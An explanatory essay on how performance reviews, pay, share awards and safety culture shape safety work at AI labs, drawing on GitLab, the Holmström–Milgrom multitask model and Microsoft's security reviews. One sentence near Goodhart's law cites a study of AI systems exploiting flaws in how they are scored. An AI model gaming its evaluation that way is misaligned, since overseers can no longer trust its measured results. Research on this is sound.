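# Performance reviews and team culture as means of steering AI developers towards safety

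## How AI companies assess their staff, and what safety conduct is

AI companies influence how their engineers and scientists work in two main ways. The formal way is through decisions about whom to hire, promote, pay more and dismiss. Companies base many of these decisions on performance reviews, which are periodic assessments of each employee's work. The informal way is through a team's unwritten rules about good work. Both matter for safety because individual employees make many decisions that affect risk, long before a board or a regulator hears of them. This is especially true at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The nuclear power, banking and health care industries have used the same means to steer staff towards safety for much longer.

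### The review cycle

Frontier labs have published little about how they review their staff. One of the fullest public accounts of staff reviews comes from GitLab, a software company that puts its internal handbook online. The handbook's *Talent Assessment* page describes a cycle that ran from January to May 2026, with steps broadly similar to those at bigger firms.

A review cycle starts with goals. At Google, whose current system dates from May 2022, employee and manager agree on which work matters most and discuss progress during the year. GitLab measures people against a "job family", its version of the job ladder common at technology companies, which lists what the company expects at each level of seniority. Under GitLab's 2026 timetable, employees then had twelve days in January to write a self-assessment, which was voluntary but strongly encouraged, and they could use an AI model to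 help. GitLab's *360 Feedback* describes a scheme in which managers, the people who report to them and staff in other departments all comment on one another.

In the last week of January, each GitLab manager proposed two three-grade ratings per person, one for performance over the past year and one for growth potential, meaning how ready the person is for bigger work. GitLab tells managers to base 60% of the performance grade on job duties and 40% on "competencies", which include how far the person lives up to the company's stated values. The worksheet for calculating this is optional, so managers may not apply the 40% strictly. Competencies are still the obvious place to assess safety conduct in a system like this one, and Microsoft did something similar when it added security to its Connect reviews.

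GitLab spent February on calibration, the meetings in which managers compare their ratings and adjust them to a common standard. Managers post notes at least twelve hours beforehand, giving two or three strengths and two or three weaknesses for each team member, with examples. The group rarely discusses everybody. It concentrates on people with the highest or lowest grades, and may also discuss those who are close to promotion or whose grade has changed since last year. GitLab expects about 10% of staff to receive the lowest performance grade, 60 to 65% the middle grade and 25% the top grade. It insists that this is not a quota and that calibration is not a ranking, but managers whose teams differ from these percentages should expect to discuss why.

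Many of the managers in such a meeting never saw the work, so they judge only what fits in a note. GitLab also invites leaders to comment on staff from other departments whom they have worked with. That is sensible, but if an engineer delayed another team's launch, that team's manager may be in the meeting where the engineer is assessed.

Once the assessment closes, nobody can change a rating. The pay review followed in March, managers were to tell staff the outcome at the end of April, and rises and promotions took effect on 1 May. Since the ratings covered February 2025 to January 2026, someone who did careful work at the start of that period could not get a rise for it until fifteen months later. The rating is only one input to pay, along with factors such as location, the person's place in the salary band and the budget. People on a formal improvement plan get no rise.

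Other companies differ in how often they review staff and how much is at stake. Google rates people once a year and promotes twice a year, and Fortune (2023) reported that its rating scale ran from "not enough" to "transformative" impact. Meta planned two reviews for 2026 with a bonus after each, and Fortune (2026) put the largest bonuses for top performers at 300%. According to a company memo reported by Mediaweek, Meta's employees were spending 330,000 hours per cycle on feedback about colleagues, and fewer than a quarter of managers found it helpful. That low share is discouraging for safety, because colleagues are often the only people who see whether someone ran a test properly.

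### Share awards

Ratings can also determine how many shares an employee receives. Meta makes its share grants once a year and, by Mediaweek's account, sizes them according to the average of the two ratings. At a frontier lab such awards can dwarf salary. In February, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2025 at an average of $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no shares and drew a salary of $76,000.)

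The sums were larger still when Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that about 5,300 employees together held $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each, at the offer price of $83 a share. Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, took the underlying figures from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91, and some 1.1 billion other share awards.

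Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds about $2.9 billion to the value of these holdings, or about $550,000 per employee if current staff hold all of them. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, giving the average employee a paper gain of more than $7 million that day. An annual bonus is unlikely to match that.

Shares give all staff a common interest in the company's value, which could help or harm safety. A delayed launch may lower the share price, but so may a disaster, and people with $44 million at stake have reason to fear one. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and, Fore reported, another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. If harm surfaces in 2029, whoever bought those shares will bear part of the loss. A single engineer's decision about a test will hardly ever move a $1.5 trillion valuation, but it can affect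 that engineer's pay through the performance review.

### Four everyday decisions

Safety conduct means the things developers do that affect risk. Most of it is undramatic, and a good part of it consists of four decisions that come up in ordinary AI development.

Suppose an engineer runs a routine test and the model passes a task that it failed last week, though nobody has changed anything that would explain it. Reporting this takes an afternoon, perhaps several people's, and the cause may well be a bug in the test. Or suppose a team has rushed an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which labs use before a release to look for dangerous abilities. The result looks reassuring, but someone on the team knows that the settings were wrong for half the run and has to decide whether to do it again.

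Delaying a launch is more serious because it creates problems for other teams, for sales and for whoever promised the date. Objecting to a senior colleague's plan may take no extra work, but it requires being willing to tell someone who influences one's rating that the plan is wrong.

Safety conduct is judged by what people do, not by how it turns out. An engineer who reports an odd result has acted safely even if it proves to be a bug, and keeping quiet is unsafe even if no harm follows. The number of delays or objections is a poor measure of safety conduct, because a lab that delayed every launch might be slow without being any safer. Some conduct is also harder to see. The whole company soon knows about a delayed launch, but a skipped rerun leaves no trace, so a manager writing notes for calibration cannot fault anyone for it.

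### Safety culture, safety climate and psychological safety

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a report on the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. According to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*, the agency blamed a poor safety culture at the plant and in Soviet society more widely.

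The phrase "safety culture" came into use before people agreed on what it meant. The group expanded on it in 1988, and in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) it acknowledged the lack of consensus and defined the term as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

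That leaves open how much attention an issue warrants. The group knew the idea was hard to pin down and predicted that everyone in the industry would answer, "But this is what we do already". So it proposed looking for tangible signs, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, and whether their peers respect a good safety attitude. Its advice to individual workers applies to AI development with little change. It told them to report unusual results as well as routine ones, avoid shortcuts, and stop and think when a problem arises. The group also wanted managers to talk with staff about delaying a reactor's restart for safety reasons, because such conversations make it plain that safety has priority.

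Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and easier to measure. It is what employees report in surveys about what their managers really reward and expect on safety. The Israeli researcher Dov Zohar introduced the concept in 1980 in a study of manufacturing. His dimensions, listed in *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals*, include managers' attitudes, the pace of work, and the effects of safe conduct on promotion and social status. Workers who answer questions on these dimensions report directly whether they benefit from being careful. The reasoning, according to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, is that employees learn from experience which behaviour brings reward and support, and if output ranks above safety they act accordingly. Researchers often use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a climate survey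 gives some idea of whether employees believe the values their company has written down.

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning that members can admit mistakes or disagree without punishment. Edmondson studied 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that learned more performed better. A team's confidence in its own abilities was not associated with learning once Edmondson took psychological safety into account. These are associations, so learning well may also make a team feel safer. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, which has the same title, Edmondson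 distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness and from group cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement.

A team can have plenty of psychological safety and still be careless about risk. In a lab with a poor safety climate, anyone may feel free to object to a launch while everyone knows it will go ahead. In another lab, managers may sincerely put safety first while a junior researcher hides a botched evaluation for fear of looking incompetent. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* treats psychological safety as a result of a good safety climate and a cause of people speaking up about hazards.

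### Reward, social expectation and selection

A company can influence how its staff behave in three ways. It can reward people with pay, shares and promotion, or threaten to withhold these rewards. It can set social expectations, mainly through how managers behave and what colleagues respect. It can also choose who joins and who stays.

The IAEA's advisers recommended that reactor operators give tangible rewards for commendable attitudes to safety and not base incentives on production alone. They accepted discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, but warned against sanctions that encourage people to hide errors. They wanted managers to be on site and ready to put safety before production, and they expected companies to evaluate attitudes to safety when hiring and promoting.

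Real decisions mix the routes. A promotion raises someone's pay, shows junior staff whom to imitate and may put that person in charge of the next round of ratings. It still helps to distinguish the routes because they go wrong in different ways. Rewards can lead staff to game a measure, which means raising the measured result without achieving its purpose. Social expectations may fade when a company doubles in size or when the manager who upheld them leaves. Selection need not change anybody's behaviour, so a lab that hires cautious people will look cautious even if its reviews and norms have no effect. This makes it hard to judge the effect of reviews and norms at Anthropic, which by Fore's account tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money.

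### Questions for every case

A company can easily announce that its developers now act more safely, but outsiders will find the claim hard to check. Five questions can help them check it.

1. **What conduct did the company want?** "Take security seriously" is a slogan. "Report every unexplained test result within a day" is conduct, and somebody could check it.
2. **What did the company do?** Adding a line to a review form is one thing. Managers using that line to change somebody's pay is another, and companies rarely publish evidence of it.
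3. **What did anyone measure?** A process measure counts safety conduct itself, such as completed reviews, and staff can often game it. An outcome measure counts the harm that the conduct should prevent, such as breaches or injuries; serious harm is rare, so a good year may be luck. Error reports are awkward on either reading, because a rise can mean more errors or more honesty, a puzzle that Edmondson had already met in a study of hospital teams.
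4. **Compared with what?** The best comparison is with similar teams that the company left alone, ideally chosen by lot. More often there is only the same company a year earlier.
5. **What else could explain the result?** New tools, new staff or a new law might do it. So might fear after a public scandal. Companies often overhaul their incentives just after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

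## Why rewarding measurable work can reduce safety work

A launch has a date, a list of contributors and usually some impressive numbers, while careful testing often produces nothing a manager could cite in a performance review. A company that rewards the work its managers can see may therefore get less of the safety work it also wants, even if nobody intends this.

The management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) observed in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to", often neglecting everything else. He gave the example of universities, which hope that professors will teach well but promote them almost entirely for research.

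Boettger and Greer (1994) thought Kerr was too harsh. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. Frontier labs do have two such goals, but hoping for one works poorly when managers cannot see whether it is being met, and at a lab that goal is usually safety.

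### The Holmström–Milgrom model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their main example is a school that pays teachers by test scores. Teachers may then put more effort into teaching basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Now take an engineer who divides effort between shipping, which the company can measure easily, and safety, which it cannot. For a flat salary the engineer would do some of each, because people enjoy work up to a point or think it right. The model counts effort from that unrewarded level:

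- **d1** is shipping effort beyond what the engineer would do unrewarded, and **d2** is the same for safety. A negative number means less effort than that.
- **b1** and **b2** are the incentive weights, meaning how much the engineer's reward rises with one more unit of measured shipping or safety.
- **g** is how strongly the tasks compete for the engineer's time and attention. At 0 they do not compete at all, and close to 1 they draw on the same hours.

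In money terms, the extra effort costs the engineer ½(d1² + d2² + 2g·d1·d2). Because of the squares, each additional hour is more tiring than the last. The final term means that, when g is positive, extra work on one task also makes extra work on the other more tiring.

The engineer chooses d1 and d2 to make reward minus cost as large as possible:

b1·d1 + b2·d2 − ½(d1² + d2² + 2g·d1·d2)

At the best choice, a little more of either kind of effort costs exactly what it earns. That gives two equations:

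b1 = d1 + g·d2
b2 = d2 + g·d1

Rearranging the lower equation gives d2 = b2 − g·d1. Putting this into the upper one and solving for d1, then doing the same for d2, gives:

d1 = (b1 − g·b2) / (1 − g²)
d2 = (b2 − g·b1) / (1 − g²)

Whenever g is positive, a reward for either task reduces effort on the other. With g = 0.5, the results are:

| Weight on shipping (b1) | Weight on safety (b2) | Change in shipping effort (d1) | Change in safety effort (d2) |
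|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

If one unit is ten hours a week, the engineer in the top row spends four more hours on shipping and two fewer on safety. Safety work falls because each hour spent on it now means giving up the reward for an hour of shipping, even though nobody told the engineer to be careless. Doubling the reward for shipping doubles both changes.

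If the reward for safety is half as large as the reward for shipping, safety effort returns to its starting level and shipping effort is still up by 0.3. In general, the safety reward b2 must equal g·b1 to restore safety effort, so the more the tasks compete, the larger it has to be. The values are only illustrative, and g would be hard to estimate in a real team.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, argued that the hope of promotion distorts effort much as bonuses do, because some kinds of good work are more visible than others. This matters at technology companies where engineers believe that launches lead to promotions.

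### Why paying more for safety is costly

Even if b2 = 0.15 solves the problem, setting it that high or higher has a drawback, because the company's measure of safety effort is poor. Suppose the measured result is d2 plus a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A careful engineer can then score worse than a careless one in a given year, so rewarding the result makes everyone's pay depend partly on chance.

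Most people dislike having their pay depend on chance. An engineer dislikes this gamble as much as a pay cut of ½·r·b2²·σ², where r measures how strongly the engineer dislikes risk. Doubling b2, the weight on safety, quadruples this cost, which the company ends up bearing through higher salaries or departures.

Holmström and Milgrom's general solution balances that cost against the benefits. Let v1 and v2 be the value to the company of a unit of shipping and of safety effort, assume that it measures shipping perfectly, and write k for r·σ². The best weights are then:

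b2 = v2 / (1 + k)
b1 = v1 − g·v2·k / (1 + k)

Suppose that both kinds of effort are worth 1 and g is still 0.5. If the company can measure safety perfectly, both weights should be 1. If k is 3, the weight on safety should fall to 0.25 and the weight on shipping to 0.625. If the company cannot measure safety at all, it should put no weight on safety and only 0.5 on shipping, even though it can measure shipping as well as before. If safety effort is also worth twice as much as shipping effort in this last case, the company should not reward shipping at all.

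When safety is unmeasured and shipping has a full weight of 1, shipping effort rises by 1.33 and safety effort falls by 0.67. The company gains 0.67 overall, but the extra effort adds 0.67 to the engineer's burden, so the net gain is zero.

These formulas treat each lost unit of safety effort as equally bad. Holmström and Milgrom also considered a task so important that the whole job is worthless without it. If the worker can move time freely between that task and a measurable one, any reward for the measurable one leads them to spend all their time on it. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. In their example, a bonus for finishing a house renovation on time might lead the builder to pay less attention to detail. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is closer to this case than to the one the formulas describe, since a lab gains little from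 launching on time if it has missed the danger.

Rare failures make it harder still to pay people by results. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who are meant to check an AI system's output but can pass it on unchecked. It builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that under certain payment schemes the cost of keeping people attentive can rise rapidly as the AI improves. For example, if each correct output earns a bonus and the AI's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, careful checking saves the bonus only a tenth as often. The bonus would then have to be ten times larger to motivate the same care. Outcome measures for safety have the same weakness, since serious harm is rare.

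### Weaker rewards for shipping

A company can therefore encourage safety work either by rewarding it or by rewarding competing work less. MIT Sloan, reporting on a lecture by Holmström, quoted the advice as "Don't incentivize competing tasks". Holmström thought a push for results probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, while small delays in repairing faulty parts or backup systems may have seemed low-risk.

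Weaker rewards mean fewer launches, and they may reduce the incentive to launch less than they appear to. A lab that abolishes launch bonuses but still promotes the people who launch things keeps much of the incentive. Holmström noted that firms can mute career incentives by tying pay and promotion to seniority, but a company competing for star researchers would struggle to win support for that.

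### Separate jobs, and inspections

Splitting the work avoids some of this. In a version of the model with two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmström and Milgrom found that a company should give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. It can then give the first worker strong incentives without harming the hard-to-measure work, and give the second weak ones. Each task should have only one owner, because otherwise the company would pay two people to bear the same risk.

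For a frontier lab, this supports a separate evaluation team whose pay does not depend on launches. Such a team can rerun a botched test, but it cannot notice an odd result that only an engineer on another team sees. With evaluation separated, that engineer has strong rewards for shipping and no formal duty to mention the result. Holmström and Milgrom conceded that companies cannot always separate tasks, since a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed.

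Inspection instead improves the measurement. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models workers who can skip a costly safety step and an employer who can pay to check, before any harm appears, whether they took it. If skipping a step saves an engineer $200 worth of effort and getting caught costs $2,000, checking one case in ten is enough to remove the temptation, as long as the check is reliable. Inspection suits steps that were either taken or not, such as rerunning an evaluation with the right settings. It is less useful for judging whether somebody thought hard about the result.

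### Goodhart's law

Even if a company finds a measure of safety effort, the measure may stop working. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its most familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

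Holmström described a version of the multitask model that shows how this happens. Suppose a lab rewards completed safety reviews, and an engineer can raise the count as easily by ticking boxes as by doing real reviews. Each activity costs half the square of the effort put into it. A unit of effort on real reviews is worth 1 to the lab, and box-ticking is worth nothing. With an incentive weight of b, the engineer puts effort b into each activity. The lab gets value b and the total effort costs b², leaving a net value of b − b².

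The benefit minus the cost of effort is largest when the weight b is 0.5. A weight of 1 would be right if box-ticking were impossible, but with box-ticking, the cost at that weight equals the entire benefit. The measure has no random error, but half of what it counts is worthless. Some gaming is also illegal, as when employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' knowledge.

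Holmström added that people may feel a moral dislike of such manipulation. If they do, they are less inclined to tick boxes and the lab can safely reward the count more strongly, so a healthy team culture makes a formal reward work better. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems that exploit flaws in how people score them.

### Does effort really move this way?

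Two field experiments support the basic mechanism. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) found that a bonus for quantity in Chinese factories raised output and lowered quality. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied Kenyan teachers whose bonuses depended on pupils' test scores. The teachers spent more time preparing pupils for the tests but showed little sign of teaching the subject more or better. Neither experiment concerned safety or software, and an engineer may care more about a dangerous model than a factory worker does about a faulty part.

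The model allows working hours to vary, and total effort rises by 0.2 in the top row of the table. But it assumes, through a positive g, that more shipping makes safety work more burdensome, which is sometimes false. For example, automated tests that catch faults early may save an engineer a week of debugging. If g is instead −0.5, a weight of 0.3 on shipping alone raises shipping effort by 0.4 and safety effort by 0.2.

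A company should therefore ask which kinds of safety work speed up shipping, because those may need no reward of their own. Raising the company's profits is not enough to make a separate reward unnecessary. In Holmström and Milgrom's formulas for the best incentive weights, the only interaction between tasks that matters is whether effort on one makes the other easier or harder for the worker. An engineer with no spare time can't take on safety work, however much customers value it.

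Rewarding shipping discourages safety work more than the basic example suggests when that work delays a launch, because the delay directly lowers measured shipping. If each unit of safety effort lowers the shipping measure by half a unit, the engineer with a weight of 0.3 on shipping loses 0.15 for every unit of safety effort, as if b2 were −0.15. Safety effort then falls by 0.4, twice as much as before.

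The model also assumes that reward rises at a constant rate with results, whereas review grades rise in steps. Holmström gave the example of a salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or has no chance of meeting it, and so delays sales until the next month. Under a system like GitLab's, whose rating year ends in January, the pressure to ship would be greatest for someone just below the top grade at the turn of the year. A lab might check whether people skip more tests in those weeks.

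### Do rewards weaken inner motivation?

The model treats the unrewarded level of safety effort as fixed. If rewards change that level, the result changes too. Suppose a safety reward of b2 = 0.15 exactly offsets the effort that the shipping reward draws away from safety, but being paid for safety makes the engineer see it as a chore and lowers the unrewarded level by 0.1. The company then pays for safety and gets less of it than it did before it rewarded anything.

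Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, and they have argued about it for half a century. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing, which they already enjoyed. Those children later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who got no certificate. Children who got one as a surprise did not lose interest, so the loss seems to have come from drawing for the sake of the reward.

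Reviews of later experiments disagree about whether rewards reduce inner motivation. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994) that they generally do not, and found harm mainly where people expected a tangible reward merely for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999) and found that expected tangible rewards, including rewards for doing well, reduced inner motivation, while positive feedback increased it.

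The evidence from blood donation is just as mixed. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying donors could reduce the supply. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, found some support for this in a Swedish experiment, where payment cut the share of women willing to become donors from 52% to 30% but had no significant effect among men. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, examined nearly 14,000 American blood drives and found that gifts attracted more donors, although many came from neighbouring drives.

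Crowding out is thus possible but far from inevitable. Unlike nursery-school children, engineers already receive rewards for most of what they do. If a company pays for launches but leaves safety to conscience, engineers may conclude that safety is optional. Holmström noted that performance indicators, alone or with modest bonuses, can have a surprisingly strong effect because staff learn from them what management wants. A small reward for safety might in this way raise the level of effort that engineers would put into it even without a reward.

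*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, warned against relying on measurement and pay alone to get the behaviour a company wants. One psychological account of crowding out holds that rewards do less damage to motivation when people see them as a sign of competence than when they see them as control. A manager who thanks an engineer for reporting an odd test result, and explains what the report turned up, is unlikely to weaken the engineer's motivation. A fixed payment per report is more likely to do so, and it also encourages people to report trivial things.

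## Microsoft: security in every employee's review

In August 2024, Microsoft told all of its roughly 228,000 employees that their performance reviews would now cover their contributions to security. Computer security and AI safety are different goals, but both compete with product launches for engineers' time.

### The breaches and the Review Board's verdict

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account of the causes is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts set up to study major cyber incidents.

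The hackers had stolen a signing key, which let them issue the digital passes that Microsoft's servers accept as proof that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw meant that it also gave access to the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

Microsoft used to replace its signing keys by hand. In 2021, after a large cloud outage, it stopped replacing them altogether, though it had not finished an automatic system to take over. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect, because an outage annoys customers within minutes, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it.

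The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's staff had written their own alert, using access logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It soon found that it had no evidence for this explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. By then it had disclosed a separate breach, in which Russia's foreign intelligence service accessed highly sensitive corporate email accounts and later some of the company's source code.

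The Board concluded that the 2023 breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It gave seven grounds. Besides the failures above, it noted that Microsoft had let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network in 2021 and lacked security controls that other cloud providers had. The comparison is probably the strongest evidence, since any company of this size will have some embarrassing failures. The last ground, that so many people depend on Microsoft, is a reason to expect more of the company but not really evidence about its culture.

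The Board inferred all this from the company's decisions rather than from a survey of its engineers, so its verdict does not show how ordinary staff saw their incentives. Miller (2024), in *TRANSCRIPT*, a record of a congressional hearing that June, summarised a ProPublica article in which a former employee described warning Microsoft for years about a flaw that Russian hackers later exploited. According to the article, Microsoft dismissed the warnings for fear of losing government business.

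The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to publish a plan for reform with specific dates and hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider telling teams to put off new features until security had improved, so that features and security work would not compete for resources. In the multitask model, putting off features means weakening the reward for shipping instead of adding one for security.

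### What staff have to do

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote to all staff on 3 May 2024. He told them that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security", even if that meant putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems.

That same month Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen. Security experts objected, and Microsoft changed it in June. GeekWire asked why a company that put security first had gone ahead with the feature. Recall must have been in development long before Nadella's email, so it is a weak test of whether the email worked. Public criticism may have prompted the June change as much as the new instruction did.

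Kathleen Hogan, then head of human resources, extended the idea to performance reviews in a memo of 5 August 2024, which GeekWire published. Every employee would have a "Security Core Priority" alongside two existing core priorities, one on diversity and inclusion and one on what Microsoft expects of its managers.

Microsoft calls its reviews Connects, and most employees have two or three a year. At the first Connect of the fiscal year that began in July 2024, each employee had to set the new priority. One part of it is the same for everybody, and in an optional part employees say how they will apply it in their own role or team. Before later Connects, they write down what they have done, and their manager comments and discusses it with them. Verdict reported that technical staff also had to build security into their designs from the start of a project. An outsider could check whether they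 met that requirement, but not whether everyone acted with "a security-first mindset", as Hogan requested.

HR Grapevine (2024) quoted an internal FAQ in which Microsoft called the security priority "a key input" for managers when they judge an employee's impact and recommend rewards. Employees who neglected it could miss out on promotions, pay rises and bonuses.

Microsoft did not disclose how much security counts in reviews, and there may be no fixed figure. GitLab, by comparison, publishes a percentage for competencies. After the June hearing, Government Technology's *Congress probes Microsoft on Exchange breach cyber failures* reported that reviews would cover security but that the average employee's pay would not depend specifically on it. The August FAQ went further, but it left the decision to each manager. One manager may therefore withhold a promotion over a careless design while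 another reads the security entry and takes no action. Outsiders cannot estimate how strong the incentive is, and for many employees it may be close to zero.

According to Microsoft, every employee had a Security Core Priority by December 2024 and had discussed it with their manager. The company did not say how many people had gained or lost a promotion because of it.

### What executives stand to lose

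Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July 2024 one third of the "individual performance element" of the bonuses for the company's 16 most senior executives would depend on cybersecurity alone. Some press reports gave the share as a third of the whole bonus, which is too high because much of the bonus depends on the company's financial results.

The details are in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025. Nadella's pay at target, meaning what he would get for hitting every goal exactly, works out as follows:

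| Part of Nadella's pay | Amount at target | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash bonus: financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus: security | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement |
| Cash bonus: products and customers | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement |
| Cash bonus: culture | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement |
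| Share award | $50 million | Growth of four lines of revenue, then shareholder returns |

Security thus makes up 10% of the cash bonus but only 1.25% of the total. The growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, counts for 35% of the share award. At target, that part is worth $17.5 million, 23 times as much as the part for security. This comparison understates the incentive for security a little, because a bad enough breach would drive customers away and hurt Azure too. But in most years, a delay to an Azure product would cost Nadella more than a security weakness that nobody had found yet.

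For the other top executives, half of the cash bonus depends on individual performance, so a third of that is about 17% of the bonus. For Smith, that is roughly $420,000 at target, compared with a share award of $19.5 million.

The directors scored Nadella at 140% on security for that year, out of a possible 200%, which earned him about $1.05 million. The score was good, though lower than his 160% for products and customers and 155% for culture. They cited the size of the security programme, "quantifiable progress" on its six areas of work, a new scheme for European governments, cooperation with officials and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Nearly all of these are activities rather than results, and the directors did not mention whether Microsoft had suffered fewer or less serious breaches.

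Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of security breaches, and he received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose to $79 million, most of it in shares.

At the hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner suggested that Microsoft should be able to recover security bonuses if a failure came to light later. This would fit the 2023 hack, which exploited a decision from 2021. Microsoft's policy allows it to recover executives' pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but an honest but poor security decision would not obviously count as either.

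### What Microsoft reports about the results

The Core Priority is part of the Secure Future Initiative, a larger programme that Microsoft started in November 2023. The company publishes regular progress reports on the initiative, which contain very different kinds of figures.

Training is the easiest part to measure. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees completed the mandatory Trust Code course. A similar share completes the yearly security course, which takes 90 minutes in total. Because almost everyone completes these compulsory courses, completion rates can't be used to tell careful teams from careless ones. Microsoft's score for employee satisfaction with the security course rose from 144 in fiscal 2023 to 170 in 2025, but this is evidence about the course rather than about how carefully employees work.

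Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* put engineers' sentiment about security nine points higher than in February 2024. That starting date is before the Board's report, Nadella's email and the Core Priority, so any of them could have caused the rise. Engineers who have just heard from the chief executive that security comes first may also give the answer they think the company wants. A proper safety climate survey would ask whether colleagues who delay a launch for security reasons still get promoted.

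The engineering figures are the most impressive. By July 2026, phishing-resistant login protected 99.97% of user-device combinations at Microsoft. The company had removed 1.4 million unused apps that could have given attackers a way in, and had closed public access to more than 732,000 resources. It had also fixed more than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software. These changes make attacks harder regardless of why people made them.

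Progress on the programme's own goals has been slower. In April 2025, CIO Dive reported, Microsoft considered five of its 28 objectives nearly complete and saw significant progress on another 11. Fifteen months later, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress had therefore risen from 16 to 18, which leaves ten without it if there are still 28 objectives. Microsoft adjusts the work as threats change, so the counts may not be strictly comparable.

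Neither of Microsoft's July 2026 summaries gives a count of breaches, which this work is meant to prevent. A count alone would be hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder will find more intrusions, and attackers have also improved. Two more useful measures would be the share of intrusions Microsoft discovered itself and how long the attackers had been inside. Microsoft did badly on the first in 2023, and both should improve if its staff are paying more attention.

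### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese government. The company had released fixes for two of the flaws involved on 8 July, but attackers found ways round them, and it issued stronger ones about two weeks later.

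By then every employee had had a Security Core Priority for at least seven months, but the attacks do not by themselves prove that the policy failed. They hit servers that customers run themselves, whereas most of Microsoft's published engineering figures concern its own systems. SharePoint is also more than twenty years old, and changing reviews in 2024 could not affect how carefully engineers had written its older code.

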